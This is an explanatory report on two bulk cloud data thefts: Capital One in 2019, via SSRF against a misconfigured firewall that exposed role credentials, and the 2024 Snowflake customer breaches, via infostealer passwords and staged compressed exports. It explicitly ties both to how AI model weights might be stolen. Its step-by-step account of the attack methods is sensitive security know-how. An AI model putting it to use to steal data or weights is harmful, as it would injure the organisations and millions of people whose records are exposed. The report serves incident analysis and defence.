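# Bulk data theft from cloud platforms: Capital One in 2019 and the Snowflake customers in 2024

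## What are cloud data platforms, and what was stolen from them?

A cloud data platform is a service that stores an organisation's files and tables on a provider's computers and gives access to them over the internet. The organisation rents storage space and computing time. Capital One, one of the largest American banks, moved to the cloud more fully than most of its competitors. *A Case Study of the Capital One Data Breach*, by Neto, Madnick and colleagues, reports that the bank had eight data centres of its own in 2014 and none by 2021, after it had moved its systems to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business.

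In March 2019 Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, copied the records of about 100 million people from Capital One's storage at AWS. She used credentials that AWS had issued to a misconfigured firewall server. In 2024 a small group used old stolen passwords to copy terabytes from the databases of about 165 customers of Snowflake, an American company that sells a database service. AI developers keep model weights on the same kind of rented infrastructure, so the two thefts are also evidence about how someone might steal a model. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it.

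### Files and tables

Capital One's records sat in object storage, a service that keeps whole files and hands them out over the internet to any caller with valid credentials. A coat check works in much the same way: the ticket gets you the coat, and the attendant does not ask whose coat it is. Amazon's service is S3, short for Simple Storage Service, and a named container in it is a bucket. SiliconANGLE (2019) reported in the week of the arrest that the stolen data came from S3. Thompson had once worked on S3 herself as a systems engineer, by the account of Judges Forrest and Sung (2025), in *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson*, the ruling of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit. (Forrest wrote the court's opinion, which sets out the facts; Sung dissented over the sentence.)

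Snowflake sells a data warehouse, a database service built to hold and query very large tables. A supermarket chain might load every till receipt from every shop into one, so that an analyst can ask which shops sold the most milk in March. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Breaches Snowflake Customers, Victims Extorted* describes Snowflake as a "multi-cloud" platform, meaning it runs on several large public clouds. It has more than 13,000 customers, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-US soldier gets 70 months for role in AT&T, Snowflake data thefts* (2026), so the group stole data from a little over one in a hundred of them. Companies buy a warehouse to bring together data that used to sit in separate systems, which makes the data easier to reach both for an analyst and for anyone who has the analyst's password.

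### Roles, keys and second factors

Many of the identities that read data in a cloud belong to machines. A role is a cloud identity with a list of permissions that a person or a machine can take on. It works like the night porter's key ring in a hotel, which opens the same doors for whoever is on shift. The role that mattered at Capital One was assigned to the firewall server.

Because no one sits at a server to type a password, AWS issues short-lived keys, called temporary credentials, to whoever holds a role. Anyone who obtains these credentials can use them until they expire. Neto and colleagues, following several outside analysts, conclude that Thompson obtained hers through server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker tricks a server into sending a request to an address the attacker cannot reach directly.

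The group that stole data from Snowflake's customers used passwords collected by infostealers, malware that copies saved logins from an infected computer. A password works until somebody changes it, and The Hacker News reports that some of the stolen ones dated from November 2020 and still worked years later.

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as the familiar code sent by text or email (Seattle Met, 2023). With MFA on, a thief who has bought a password still needs the code. The accounts the group entered did not have MFA enabled.

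The last term is egress, which means data leaving a system or network. An employee who emails a spreadsheet from the office to a private address causes a small amount of egress. A very damaging theft can also involve relatively little. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2019), the FBI suspected Thompson of downloading nearly 30 gigabytes from Capital One, which a home connection of 100 megabits per second can transfer in about 40 minutes.

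### Valid credentials work from anywhere

Cloud data platforms answer requests from the open internet, and unless the customer has set further conditions, a request needs only a valid credential.

If Capital One had kept the same files on a server in its own basement, a thief would have had to get into the bank's internal network and then send the files out through the bank's internet line, past any equipment the bank used to monitor traffic there. With cloud storage, the thief's laptop sends a request with a credential to the provider's public address. The provider's software checks that the credential is genuine and that the identity behind it may read the file, then sends the file. None of this traffic passes through the bank's offices or their internet line. If the bank logs such reads, the theft is recorded as reads by an identity that had permission to make them.

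The 2019 thefts came close to this. Forrest and Sung write that the stolen credentials let Thompson "authenticate directly" into the cloud environments of AWS customers. Where the permissions allowed it, she ran a "sync" command to download the stored data. Administrators use the same sort of command to make backups. Neto and colleagues, working from the FBI's complaint, list three commands in the Capital One theft. The first obtained the credentials, the second listed the bank's buckets, and the third copied their contents. Only the first exploited the misconfigured firewall; the other two are everyday storage operations.

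Encryption did not prevent the theft either. Capital One routinely encrypted its data, but it said afterwards that "the unauthorized access also enabled the decrypting of data". The bank did not explain how. Cloud platforms usually decrypt a file for any identity that has permission to read the file and use its key, which would explain it. Encryption of that kind protects against theft of the physical disk, which Thompson did not need.

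The thefts from Snowflake's customers were even simpler, and The Hacker News says they involved "No exploit, no flaw in the platform." The group logged in with credentials stolen by infostealers. Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that investigated the thefts with Snowflake, found that the infostealers had mostly infected "non-Snowflake owned systems", as quoted by TechTarget.

A customer can make a stolen credential less useful by adding login requirements, such as MFA or a network allow list. SiliconANGLE (2024) describes an allow list as a rule that blocks logins from outside approved locations, such as the company's office building. Mandiant found no allow lists on the Snowflake databases that the group had entered.

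### Who looks after what

Cloud providers and their customers divide the work of protecting data, an arrangement the industry calls shared responsibility. The provider looks after the buildings, the machines and the software of the service itself. The customer decides which people and machines get an account, what each may read, whether a login needs a second factor (MFA) and which networks may connect. Capital One was therefore responsible for its firewall settings, and SiliconANGLE reported in 2019 that the bank accepted responsibility for the misconfiguration. In 2024, each Snowflake customer was likewise responsible for the passwords and MFA settings on its accounts.

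Both thefts exploited common types of weakness, and only their size was unusual. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons* attributes 47.1% of cloud incidents in the first half of 2025 to weak or absent credentials, the weakness in the Snowflake accounts, and 29.4% to misconfigurations, the weakness at Capital One. For the second half of the year, Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* attributes 83% of compromises to identity compromise. The categories differ, so the figures don't establish a trend, and a cloud provider has an interest in finding that incidents start with its customers.

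### What the thieves took

According to Capital One, the largest category of data Thompson copied was information from credit card applications made by consumers and small businesses between 2005 and early 2019, including names, addresses, phone numbers, dates of birth and self-reported income. She also copied some existing customers' credit scores, balances and payment histories, and fragments of transaction data from 23 days. The bank counted far fewer of the most sensitive items: about 140,000 US Social Security numbers, about 80,000 linked bank account numbers and roughly a million Canadian Social Insurance Numbers. In January 2021, a year and a half after the theft was discovered, the bank was still analyzing the files and found the Social Security numbers of about 4,700 more people.

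Capital One estimated that the breach affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. Forrest and Sung give 98 million Americans, a difference that rounding could explain. Seattle Met calculates that the American figure is close to 40% of the country's adults, and reports that the lawyers on both sides of the trial had to concede that their own data might have been stolen.

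Thirty gigabytes spread over 106 million people is less than 300 bytes each, about as much as a few typed lines. CyberScoop's *Accused Capital One hacker had as much as 30 terabytes* reported that investigators preparing for trial had far more data, between 20 and 30 terabytes. That was the evidence in the whole case against Thompson, who took data from at least 30 organisations, so it does not measure the bank's loss.

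Accounts also differ slightly on when the access occurred. The bank says 22 and 23 March 2019, while prosecutors give a period starting on 12 March, according to Fortune's *Hacker May Have Stolen Info About Millions of Capital One Customers* (2019).

The data stolen from Snowflake's customers was more varied because it came from more kinds of organisation. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) names Ticketmaster, LendingTree, Advance Auto Parts and Neiman Marcus among the victims, and The Record adds the bank Santander and one of the largest American school districts. The Justice Department published the fullest official list of what the group took in *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty to Hacking U.S. Cloud Storage Provider*, a press release of 5 August 2026 on the guilty plea of Connor Moucka, a member of the group. The list covers call and text histories, bank details, payroll records, passport and driver's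 licence numbers, Social Security numbers, and Drug Enforcement Administration registration numbers. Prosecutors give the volume only as billions of records and terabytes of data.

The count of 165 victims is less certain than it looks. By June 2024, Mandiant and Snowflake had notified that many organisations that they were potentially exposed. Computer Weekly's *More than 160 Snowflake customers hit in targeted data theft spree* already treated them all as compromised, and the Justice Department now does the same, citing "at least 165 customers". The Hacker News, which traced this shift, also notes that an official in the department's own release says "over 150". Prosecutors have never named Snowflake, and the identification comes from Snowflake and Mandiant.

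The Justice Department says the thefts affected "at least 100 million individuals", and AT&T alone accounts for that many. The phone company confirmed in July 2024 that the thieves had taken records of nearly all its cellular customers' calls and texts from May to October 2022, and KrebsOnSecurity puts those customers at more than 100 million. The total across all the victim companies is almost certainly higher, but the same person may well appear in several companies' databases, and nobody has published a count without duplicates. The Record gives about 560 million users for Ticketmaster alone, but it doesn't attribute the number to the company or a court, so the number deserves no more trust than a claim by the attackers.

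In both cases the first warning came from outside the victim. Capital One learned of its theft from an email. Candid.Technology's *UNC5537 targets Snowflake customer databases in extensive data theft* reports that in the Snowflake campaign, stolen records came to light first, and investigators traced them to one customer's database. UNC5537 is Mandiant's label for the group.

The table gives the source of each figure, noting where it comes from prosecutors, investigators or the press. Few of the figures are strictly court findings, and none is based on an attacker's claim alone.

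| | Capital One, 2019 | Snowflake customers, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of the theft | Company statement: 22–23 March 2019 | Prosecutors: February to October 2024 |
| Way in | Court finding: stolen security credentials. Company statement: a configuration vulnerability | Prosecutors: stolen logins. Mandiant's finding: old passwords from infostealers |
| Victims | Court finding: Capital One, among at least 30 organisations that Thompson robbed | Prosecutors: at least 165 organisations |
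| People affected | Court finding: 98 million Americans. Company statement: about 100 million in the US and 6 million in Canada | Prosecutors: at least 100 million |
| Volume | Press report of the FBI's allegation: nearly 30 gigabytes | Prosecutors: terabytes |
| How discovered | Company statement: an outsider's report on 17 July 2019 | Press account of Mandiant's findings: stolen records surfaced in April 2024 |

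## How did the Capital One attacker reach the bank's storage?

Thompson found Capital One by scanning millions of addresses in Amazon's cloud for servers with a particular mistake in their firewall settings. She then used three commands to get from the firewall to the bank's files, and at each step the software that received her request treated it as legitimate.

Nearly everything the public knows about Thompson's method comes from the criminal case. Joel Martini, the FBI agent in charge of the investigation, gave the first account in *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (2019) on the day of the arrest. He took much of his detail from Capital One, which had searched its own logs. The U.S. Attorney's Office described seven more victims in its *Superseding Indictment* (2021). Both documents contain allegations, whereas Forrest and Sung wrote their summary of the facts after a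 jury convicted Thompson of wire fraud and six computer offences in June 2022. Their account is therefore the most reliable, but it is very short and leaves out the firewall.

### Scanning for a misconfigured firewall

An IP address is the number other computers use to reach a device on the internet. Forrest and Sung write that Thompson's script scanned millions of public IP addresses associated with AWS. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's press release on the verdict, *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions*, she built the scanning tool herself, and prosecutors used her texts and online chats to show the jury how she had used it.

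The tool looked for a fault in web application firewalls. Such a firewall sits in front of a website and reads each incoming request, blocking those that resemble known attacks and passing the rest to the servers behind it. Prosecutors alleged that Thompson was looking for servers whose firewall settings let outside commands reach the server, which would then execute them.

At this stage she had a list of weak servers but no data. The servers had answered her probes because public web servers answer requests from anyone. The probes didn't reveal her home IP address because she sent them through IPredator, a virtual private network (VPN) service with servers in Sweden, and Tor, a network that routes traffic through several relays. Both show the receiving server the address of the last relay instead of the sender's. In a June 2019 chat, she gave her route as IPredator, then Tor, then S3.

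### Relaying a request to the metadata service

Firewalls normally relay requests, but Capital One's would also relay them to the cloud's metadata service, according to Krebs on Security's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019), which relied on an unnamed source with direct knowledge of the investigation. This service is reachable only from inside a cloud server, which uses it to fetch the temporary credentials for its role.

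Thompson used server-side request forgery (SSRF), described in the previous section, to reach the metadata service, which she could not have contacted from her own computer. The firewall software handled her message like any other web request and passed it on. The metadata service accepted it because it came from a server that was allowed to use the service. It was as if a receptionist had put an outside caller through to the internal line on which staff collect their door codes, where the call would appear to come from the front desk.

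Martini does not use the term SSRF. He writes that a firewall misconfiguration "permitted commands to reach and be executed by that server", which describes the result but not the technique. The best evidence for SSRF comes from Amazon. Stephen Schmidt, the chief security officer of AWS, wrote to Senator Ron Wyden on 13 August 2019 that "we believe a SSRF attack was used", as quoted in CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services*. Amazon had good reason to avoid that admission, because it had told Krebs on Security in the week of the arrest that the metadata service had not caused the breach in any way, and critics were already complaining that the service was too easy to abuse.

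Other accounts agree with Amazon but provide less evidence. Evan Johnson, a security manager at the internet company Cloudflare, published an early reconstruction based on SSRF, which TechTarget presents as a theory. The Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, a press release that asked regulators to investigate Amazon, states as fact that the attacker used SSRF. SSRF is therefore very likely, but this conclusion rests on the belief of Amazon, which ran the service, and not on a court finding.

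Accounts also disagree about the order of events. According to Schmidt, Thompson first gained access through the misconfigured firewall and only then used SSRF, which was "not the primary factor" and one of several methods that would have worked. According to Krebs on Security, she got in by tricking the firewall into relaying a request. The Krebs version fits the complaint better, because Martini describes a file in which a single command obtained the credentials, with no earlier break-in step. The file may not have contained everything she did, but Schmidt's version also suits Amazon because it puts the customer's mistake first.

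The make of the firewall is less certain. Krebs on Security identifies it as ModSecurity, an open-source product, running with the Apache web server. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Cloud Penetration Testing the Capital One Breach* names nginx as the web server. ModSecurity can run with either, so the two accounts may differ only about the server. Krebs has the better source, someone with knowledge of the investigation. Johnson pointed out that the firewall's standard detection rules covered a dozen or so kinds of attack, but not SSRF. With only those rules, the firewall would have given no protection against this attack.

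### Collecting the firewall's credentials

In 2019 the metadata service did not check who was asking for a server's credentials. "There is no authentication and no authorization to access the service," Johnson wrote, as quoted by TechTarget. The protection lay in the address, which outsiders could not reach, and a firewall that relayed outsiders' requests removed it. (Amazon later added a hardened version, IMDSv2, which Wiz's *Capital One incident March 2019* (2019) judges would have kept the credentials from Thompson.)

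The reply gave Thompson the temporary credentials of a role whose name ended in "WAF-Role" (WAF stands for web application firewall). Her request had come through the firewall server, so the metadata service treated it as one of the server's routine requests for its own credentials. She could now send requests directly to Amazon's storage, and she needed the firewall again only when the credentials expired.

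Her lawyers later argued that the servers had authorised her by automatically handing over the credentials in response to valid commands. Judge Robert Lasnik of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington rejected this in his *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Counts 2 Through 8* (2022). He wrote that only the owner of a computer, or someone with similar authority, can authorise access to it, and that the technical ability to get in is not permission. He described a related argument, that she had guessed no passwords, as a claim to have "found a key rather than smashed the window".

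Lasnik was less sure about the scanning. He called it a grey area whether entering a server without a login is illegal when the owner never meant it to be public. Finding and first contacting the misconfigured servers might therefore have been legal. But the allegation that Thompson took and used other people's credentials was enough for the charges to stand. He left the facts to the jury, which convicted her three months later.

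### Listing the buckets and copying them

Thompson used the role's credentials to request a list of Capital One's S3 buckets, and S3 returned more than 700 names. The request succeeded because the firewall's role had permission to list the buckets, although Capital One told Martini that the role was not used to do so in the ordinary course of business. A later section covers why the firewall had this permission.

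The amount of data Thompson could take with the last command, "sync", depended entirely on the role's permissions. Krebs on Security reports that the role could list and read every file in any bucket. Martini more cautiously writes that the command copied data from the buckets that the role had permission to copy from. When Capital One tested the commands, it could extract data from "certain of" the buckets. So 700 is the number of buckets Thompson listed, and the complaint gives no number for those she copied.

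Thompson copied the files to a server at her home in Seattle. S3 handled the copying as it would a backup by an authorised user, and prosecutors at the U.S. Attorney's Office made this part of the wire fraud charge. They argued in the indictment that each time Thompson sent a copy command, she implicitly claimed to be a user with permission to send it.

Capital One's logs recorded the requests, and investigators later used them to date the theft.

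| Date in 2019 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March | Someone using an IPredator address tried to reach the bank's data | Martini |
| 22 March | Someone using the firewall's role listed the buckets several times through Tor and ran the copy command a number of times, partly through IPredator | Martini |
| 22 and 23 March | The intruder obtained the data | Capital One |
| 21 April | Someone listed the buckets again through IPredator; a file posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code, carries a matching timestamp | Martini |
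| 26 June | A user called "erratic", Thompson's alias, posted a list of files, two of them labelled with the name of the firewall's role | Martini |

The table shows why the dates in the previous section differ. Prosecutors count from 12 March, when the logs show an attempt, while the bank counts only the two days when data left its storage.

The file of 21 April is the most important evidence about the method. It contained the three commands, the bucket names and the address of the bank's server, and the web address of the page it was on included Thompson's full name. Capital One found that the bucket names matched its own. It also ran the commands after an outsider sent it a link to the file in July, and they still worked. Anyone who knew the method could apparently have repeated the theft at any time in those four months.

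### What the copied files contained

The complaint doesn't state the volume of stolen data, but KrebsOnSecurity reported in 2019 that the FBI put it at nearly 30 gigabytes. That is small for 106 million people, which may be because the data was compressed. One file name in the complaint ends in "snappy.parquet". Parquet is a format for large tables that stores each column together, and Snappy is a compression method. Columns of birth dates or postcodes compress well because many of their values repeat.

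Martini used the same file to connect Thompson to the theft. Between 1 January and 20 July, the firewall's role was used to open the file only once, on 22 March. On 4 July, a user whose name began with "paigea" posted a message asking for information about the file.

According to Martini's complaint, the thief took approximately 120,000 Social Security numbers and 77,000 bank account numbers. Capital One's own announcement put the figures at 140,000 and 80,000. The bank said the thief got no credit card account numbers or customer logins.

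### Why encryption failed and tokenisation held

Capital One encrypted its files in storage, but cloud platforms usually decrypt a file for any role with permission to read it and use its key. The attacker had such a role's credentials, so the encryption did not protect the files.

Capital One attributed the decryption to the "particular circumstances" of the incident but did not say what they were. The complaint supports the explanation above, since none of the three commands dealt with decryption. The files were most likely decrypted automatically as they were copied. The security blogger Schoening writes that the attacker gained access to the encryption keys themselves, but he cites no evidence, and she would not have needed the keys.

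The bank also protected some fields with tokenisation, which replaces a sensitive value with a made-up one, the token, before the record goes into storage. Capital One explains that a token can keep the format of the original, so the token for a Social Security number still has nine digits with dashes. Because the same number always produces the same token, an analyst can match a customer's records across two tables without seeing the real number.

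Tokenization protects data even in the kind of theft that defeats encryption at rest. When the platform decrypted a file for Thompson, the Social Security column still held tokens. She would have needed access to a separate system or key to turn them back into real numbers.

The protection covered most Social Security numbers in the files, and Schoening writes that it also covered account numbers. It did not cover names, addresses, dates of birth or credit history, according to Martini, so those fields were readable for everyone in the data. Over 99 percent of Social Security numbers were not exposed, according to the bank's press release, reprinted in Arlington Cardinal's *Capital One Provides Initial Details on Hack*. If the 140,000 exposed numbers were less than one percent of the total, the files held more than 14 million. That fits the "tens of millions of applications" that the bank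 reported to the FBI.

Thompson may not have noticed the tokens. In a private message on 18 June, she claimed to have Social Security numbers with full names and dates of birth, but most of the nine-digit numbers in her files were probably tokens, which look like real Social Security numbers.

It is less clear why the files contained any real numbers. Schoening says the bank's rules required tokens in the Social Security field, but some records also had a Social Security number in a field for employee IDs, which the rules did not cover. He says the rules also left out Canadian Social Insurance Numbers. He gives no source for either claim, so both remain unconfirmed. The Canadian figures are consistent with his second claim. The theft exposed about one million Social Insurance Numbers among the six million Canadians affected, or one for every six people, compared with one Social Security number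 for every 700 or so Americans affected.

Schoening also suspects that Capital One made its tokens with encryption that preserves the number's format. Such tokens depend on their own key, and a thief who had it could reverse them all. Schoening prefers random tokens, which have no mathematical connection to the original number. The system looks them up in a separate table, which a thief would also have to steal.

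### The other victims

Capital One was one of many victims. Judges Forrest and Sung write that Thompson obtained credentials from at least 200 organisations and data from at least 30 of them. On those figures, roughly one in seven of the organisations that lost credentials also lost data. The judges note that she downloaded data "if the credentials permitted", so many of the other roles probably lacked permission to read anything worth taking, though she may also not have tried some of them.

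The U.S. Attorney's Office described seven other victims in its indictment but did not name them. They were a state agency, a foreign telecommunications group, a public research university and four technology companies, which worked in digital rights management, data protection, call-centre software and teaching software.

The dated charges for these victims run from 5 March to 5 April 2019, so the Capital One theft came midway through about a month of similar intrusions.

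Some of the stolen credentials also let Thompson create new virtual servers in her victims' cloud accounts. She used these servers to mine cryptocurrency, which means earning digital money by solving computational puzzles. The coins went to her own online wallet, while the victims were billed for the computing power. Forrest and Sung add that she deleted evidence of the mining from the companies' logs. Prosecutors said the mining began by 10 March and continued until at least 5 August, a week after her arrest, so some of the programs apparently kept running while she was in custody.

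## How were the Snowflake customers' databases copied?

The group that stole from Snowflake's customers logged in with other people's user names and passwords. It looked through the tables that each login could read, used Snowflake to pack the valuable ones into compressed files, and downloaded the files to rented servers. Thompson had needed a misconfigured firewall to get her credentials, but this group could find credentials in collections of stolen logins that criminals were already trading.

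Most of the public detail comes from two investigations. Mandiant investigated the victims' incidents and published its main findings on 10 June 2024. A week later, Mandiant (2024) added a guide to searching Snowflake logs for the same activity. The U.S. Attorney's Office's indictment of Connor Moucka and John Binns, *United States v. Moucka & Binns* (2024), has less detail on the method but gives dates for six victims, identified by number. Moucka has since pleaded guilty to four of the twenty counts, and the rest are still allegations.

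### Where the passwords came from

An infostealer typically arrives in a download that looks harmless, such as a pirated game. It copies the logins saved in the computer's browser and sends them to whoever runs the malware. The data stolen from one computer, which criminals call a log, is mostly a list of web addresses with a user name and password for each. Criminals sell logs in bulk or give them away on forums, and other criminals search them for logins they can use.

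A freelance analyst might play games on the laptop she also uses for work. If malware infects it, the log of stolen logins might include those for her bank, her streaming account and three clients' Snowflake accounts. The person who infected the laptop may have wanted only the bank login, but anyone who searches the log later can find the others.

Mandiant thinks UNC5537 probably built its list of Snowflake logins "by accessing a variety of different sources of infostealer logs", as quoted in iTnews' *Mandiant finds "significant volume" of data stolen from Snowflake environments*, but TechTarget describes infostealers as tools the group used itself. Prosecutors allege that the group "stole or otherwise obtained" the credentials, which allows for either account.

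The evidence suggests that the group took passwords from old infostealer logs rather than running the malware itself. CyberMaterial's *UNC5537*, a summary of Mandiant's findings, lists six infostealers (Vidar, RisePro, RedLine, Raccoon Stealer, Lumma and MetaStealer), and a small group would have little reason to run six. Some of the infections were also years old. According to CyberMaterial's *UNC5537 Attacks Snowflake Customers* (2024), the oldest infection to produce a password the group used dated from November 2020, almost three and a half years before the group's first known login.

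Mandiant found that at least 79.7% of the accounts the group used had credentials that had leaked before the campaign. The true share may be higher, because criminals also sell logs privately and investigators may have missed some leaks. Cyber Security News gives the same figure for accounts without MFA, which is probably a mix-up, since all the compromised accounts lacked MFA. TechTarget, summarizing the same findings, reports that most of the targeted customers had already had credentials leaked.

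Many of the infected computers belonged to contractors, who used personal devices to access several clients' systems, according to Cyber Security News. A company usually can't install security software on a contractor's own laptop or check it for malware, as it can with its employees' laptops, even though an infection there can expose every client the contractor works for.

Across all of Mandiant's investigations in 2024, stolen credentials were the way in for 16% of the intrusions whose starting point it could identify, up from 10% the year before, according to its *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025). Phishing emails accounted for 14% and software exploits for 33%. Mandiant could not identify the starting point of another third of the intrusions. A login with a valid password is easy to overlook, so the true share for stolen credentials may be higher.

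Criminals have since turned to other types of credentials. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) describes attackers who steal session cookies and long-lived tokens, which a service issues after a login so that the user or program doesn't have to log in again. A thief who has one may not need the password or the second factor.

### Logging in

Each Snowflake customer has its own instance, a separate database environment that only the customer's users should be able to enter. A stolen login opened one company's instance, so the group needed at least one working login for each company it stole from. Within an instance, each user can read only certain parts.

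The group often logged in through Snowsight, Snowflake's web interface, or SnowSQL, its command-line program. CyberMaterial adds that the group connected from addresses belonging to two commercial VPN services, Mullvad and Private Internet Access. Prosecutors allege that some of the logins also passed through a computer in western Washington State, which would have made them look like American traffic. The victims' instances accepted a correct password from any address, so the origin of a login would have had little effect on whether it succeeded.

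Snowflake said the unauthorized access did not result from a vulnerability in its product, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's alert *Unauthorized user access to Snowflake customer accounts* (2024) repeated this. Snowflake had an interest in that conclusion, but other evidence supports it. Mandiant traced every incident it worked on to a customer's credentials and found no sign that the attackers entered through Snowflake's corporate systems. Prosecutors, who had no reason to protect the company, also allege that the group used stolen credentials.

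The first victim listed in the indictment is the software provider itself, which prosecutors describe in terms that fit Snowflake. They allege that Moucka and Binns accessed its network between 17 April and 24 May 2024 and searched one of its own instances. This does not contradict Mandiant, which ruled out Snowflake's systems as the route to the customers but did not claim that nobody had accessed those systems. The dates also support Mandiant's conclusion, since the group had allegedly entered three customers' instances by 14 April, three days before the first dated access to the provider.

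### Finding the valuable tables

After logging in with stolen credentials, the group first had to find out what data each customer stored and where. A large warehouse may hold thousands of tables, many with unhelpful names.

The group had written or obtained a small program, which it called "Rapeflake" and Mandiant calls FROSTBITE, that listed an instance's users, current roles, IP addresses, session numbers and organisation name. There were two versions, one in Java and one for Microsoft's .NET system. Each connected through a driver, the software that lets a program in a given language query a database, so its queries went through the same channel as those from a customer's own software. Prosecutors allege that the group ran the program in three victims' instances on 17 April, and in two of them again on 19 April.

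The group also used DBeaver Ultimate, a publicly available program for browsing and querying databases. In one investigation, Mandiant found that the intruder used DBeaver for initial exploration, a Java program (possibly FROSTBITE) for more precise queries, and SnowSQL for the large downloads.

The intruder checked the login's permissions before choosing a table. Mandiant found that long runs of these checks, often naming individual users, came before several of the thefts. It also saw thousands of identical queries spread over three days, which suggests that someone ran a script more than once.

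### Exporting the data

Once the group had found its way around, it ran much the same commands at one customer after another. CyberMaterial gives the sequence:

1. **List the tables.** The group asked Snowflake for the databases and tables in the instance. A new analyst would do the same on her first day.
2. **Select from them.** A select query returns the contents of a table, or only the rows and columns that the user asks for. The group used it to download individual tables that interested it.
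3. **Create a temporary stage.** A stage is a file area in Snowflake through which customers load tables or export them. The group looked at what stages already existed, then created its own and marked them as temporary.
4. **Copy the data into the stage.** Snowflake wrote the data into files there. The group had it compress them in the gzip format, which made them smaller and quicker to download.
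5. **Fetch the files.** A last command downloaded the files from the stage to a folder on the computer the group was using.

The stage was useful because the tables were large. A select query alone works for a few thousand rows, but streaming billions of rows across the internet as query results is awkward. With a stage, Snowflake's computers read and compress the data, and the user only has to download the finished files. Customers pay for the computing time they use, so Snowflake presumably billed the victims for this work.

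Prosecutors allege that Moucka used stolen credentials to enter a telecommunications company's instance on 14 April and that copying began the same day. It continued on 15 and 24 April, by which time the thieves had about 50 billion records of calls and texts.

The group copied the files to virtual private servers, which anyone can rent by the month. Mandiant saw the group download data to servers at Alexhost, a Moldovan provider, and store stolen data with several other hosting companies and on Mega, a cloud storage service. According to the indictment, the group rented many of its servers under false identities and later used part of a victim's ransom payment to pay for some infrastructure.

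### Why every step looked legitimate

Companies routinely run exports like these, for example to back up a table, send figures to a supplier or move data to another system. Mandiant's investigators had trouble telling the thieves' exports from legitimate ones, and had to filter out the activity of several common data tools to find them. Mandiant warns in its guide that in-house backup jobs use the same staging and compression commands.

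The security company Mitiga (2024) points out that, by default, Snowflake users could export data even more directly, by writing it from a table straight to an outside web address. In the sequence that Mandiant recorded, the group did not need to do this, because it put the files into a stage inside Snowflake and then downloaded them.

Snowflake would have struggled to remove any of the five operations without hindering ordinary users. Analysts need select queries to do their jobs, and companies need to export their tables to leave Snowflake easily. Snowflake ran the commands because the passwords were correct and the accounts had permission to read the tables.

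In the wire fraud charges, prosecutors treat each login and command as a false claim to be an authorised user, as they did in Thompson's case. Mandiant did not consider the group's methods particularly new or sophisticated. According to SiliconANGLE, Mandiant attributed the breadth of the campaign to the growing trade in infostealer data and to "missed opportunities to further secure credentials".

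### What the theft left behind

Snowflake deletes a temporary stage and the files in it when the user's session ends, so users don't have to clean up after an export. A victim who looked a week later would find the original tables unchanged and no export files.

The query log is separate from the stage, and Snowflake does not erase the log when a session ends. The records that Mandiant searched cover the past 365 days by default. They include each query's text, time and user name, the address it came from and the program that sent it. Snowflake also keeps a list of stages, including deleted ones, with their creation and deletion dates. If a stage pointed to storage outside Snowflake, the list includes the storage's address.

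A victim could usually work out which tables the thieves had exported, even though it could not recover the files. Measuring how much data they had taken was harder. After discussing the matter with Snowflake, Mandiant concluded that the log's figures for data sent over the network were not entirely accurate, and it warned investigators not to use them to tell a client how many bytes it had lost. A company could instead check the size of the tables named in the queries, but this works well only if the tables have not changed much since the theft.

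### Victims and volumes

The indictment is the best starting point for working out what each victim lost, because it separates what the thieves copied from what they advertised. It doesn't name the victims, as CyberScoop's *Here's the indictment against two men allegedly responsible for Snowflake customer breach* notes. The identifications in the table's last column are therefore based on press reports or on how well a company fits the indictment's description.

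| Victim in the indictment | Access in 2024 | Data copied, according to prosecutors | Size, and whose figure it is | Probable company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: software provider | 17 April–24 May | Results of searches in its own instance | No figure | Snowflake |
| 2: telecommunications company | 14–28 April | Call and text records, including dialled numbers | Prosecutors: about 50 billion records. Company: nearly all its cellular customers | AT&T |
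| 3: retailer | 14 April–24 May | Names, email and home addresses, dates of birth, gift card numbers | Prosecutors: millions of customers | Possibly Neiman Marcus or Advance Auto Parts |
| 4: entertainment company | 14 April–18 May | Account numbers and home addresses | Seller's offer: hundreds of millions of customers. Press, without a source: more than half a billion users | Ticketmaster |
| 5: healthcare company | 24 May–1 June | Names and identification numbers | Seller's offer: over a million customers | Unclear |
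| 6: European company with American staff | 17 April–8 May | Employees' names, addresses, Social Security numbers and payroll records | No figure | Possibly Santander |

AT&T is the safest match. TechRadar's *US government identifies hackers who stole 50 billion AT&T records* calls it the "most likely" telecommunications victim, and the number of stolen records is consistent with that. AT&T had at least 100 million cellular customers, so fifty billion records covering six months would be at most about 500 per customer, or fewer than three calls and texts a day.

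The evidence for the Ticketmaster figures is weaker. "Hundreds of millions" comes from the prosecutors' description of an offer that a member of the group posted on a criminal forum on 27 May 2024, so it may only repeat the seller's claim. Sellers have reason to exaggerate, since a bigger number raises the price and puts more pressure on the victim. TicketNews' *Two Indicted for Snowflake Hack That Led to Ticketmaster Breach* (2024) states that the attack put the personal and credit card data of over half a billion users up for ransom, but gives no source. Prosecutors mention account numbers and home addresses for this victim, but not credit cards.

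People who claimed to be selling stolen data were also the first to name some of the victims. When SiliconANGLE covered Mandiant's findings in June 2024, it listed Ticketmaster and LendingTree, the loan company that owns the insurance site QuoteWizard, as affected. Its only evidence for Advance Auto Parts was a post on a hacker forum. KrebsOnSecurity has since named Advance Auto Parts and Neiman Marcus as victims.

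LendingTree and the Los Angeles schools, both reported victims, do not fit any of the six descriptions. That is no reason to doubt the reports, because prosecutors allege that the group took data from at least ten organisations and describe only some of them.

### Did the thefts begin in February or April?

Mandiant dates the group's first activity to 14 April 2024, according to TechTarget. In its release on Moucka's guilty plea, the Justice Department says he and his partners used stolen logins to compromise customers' data "between February and October 2024".

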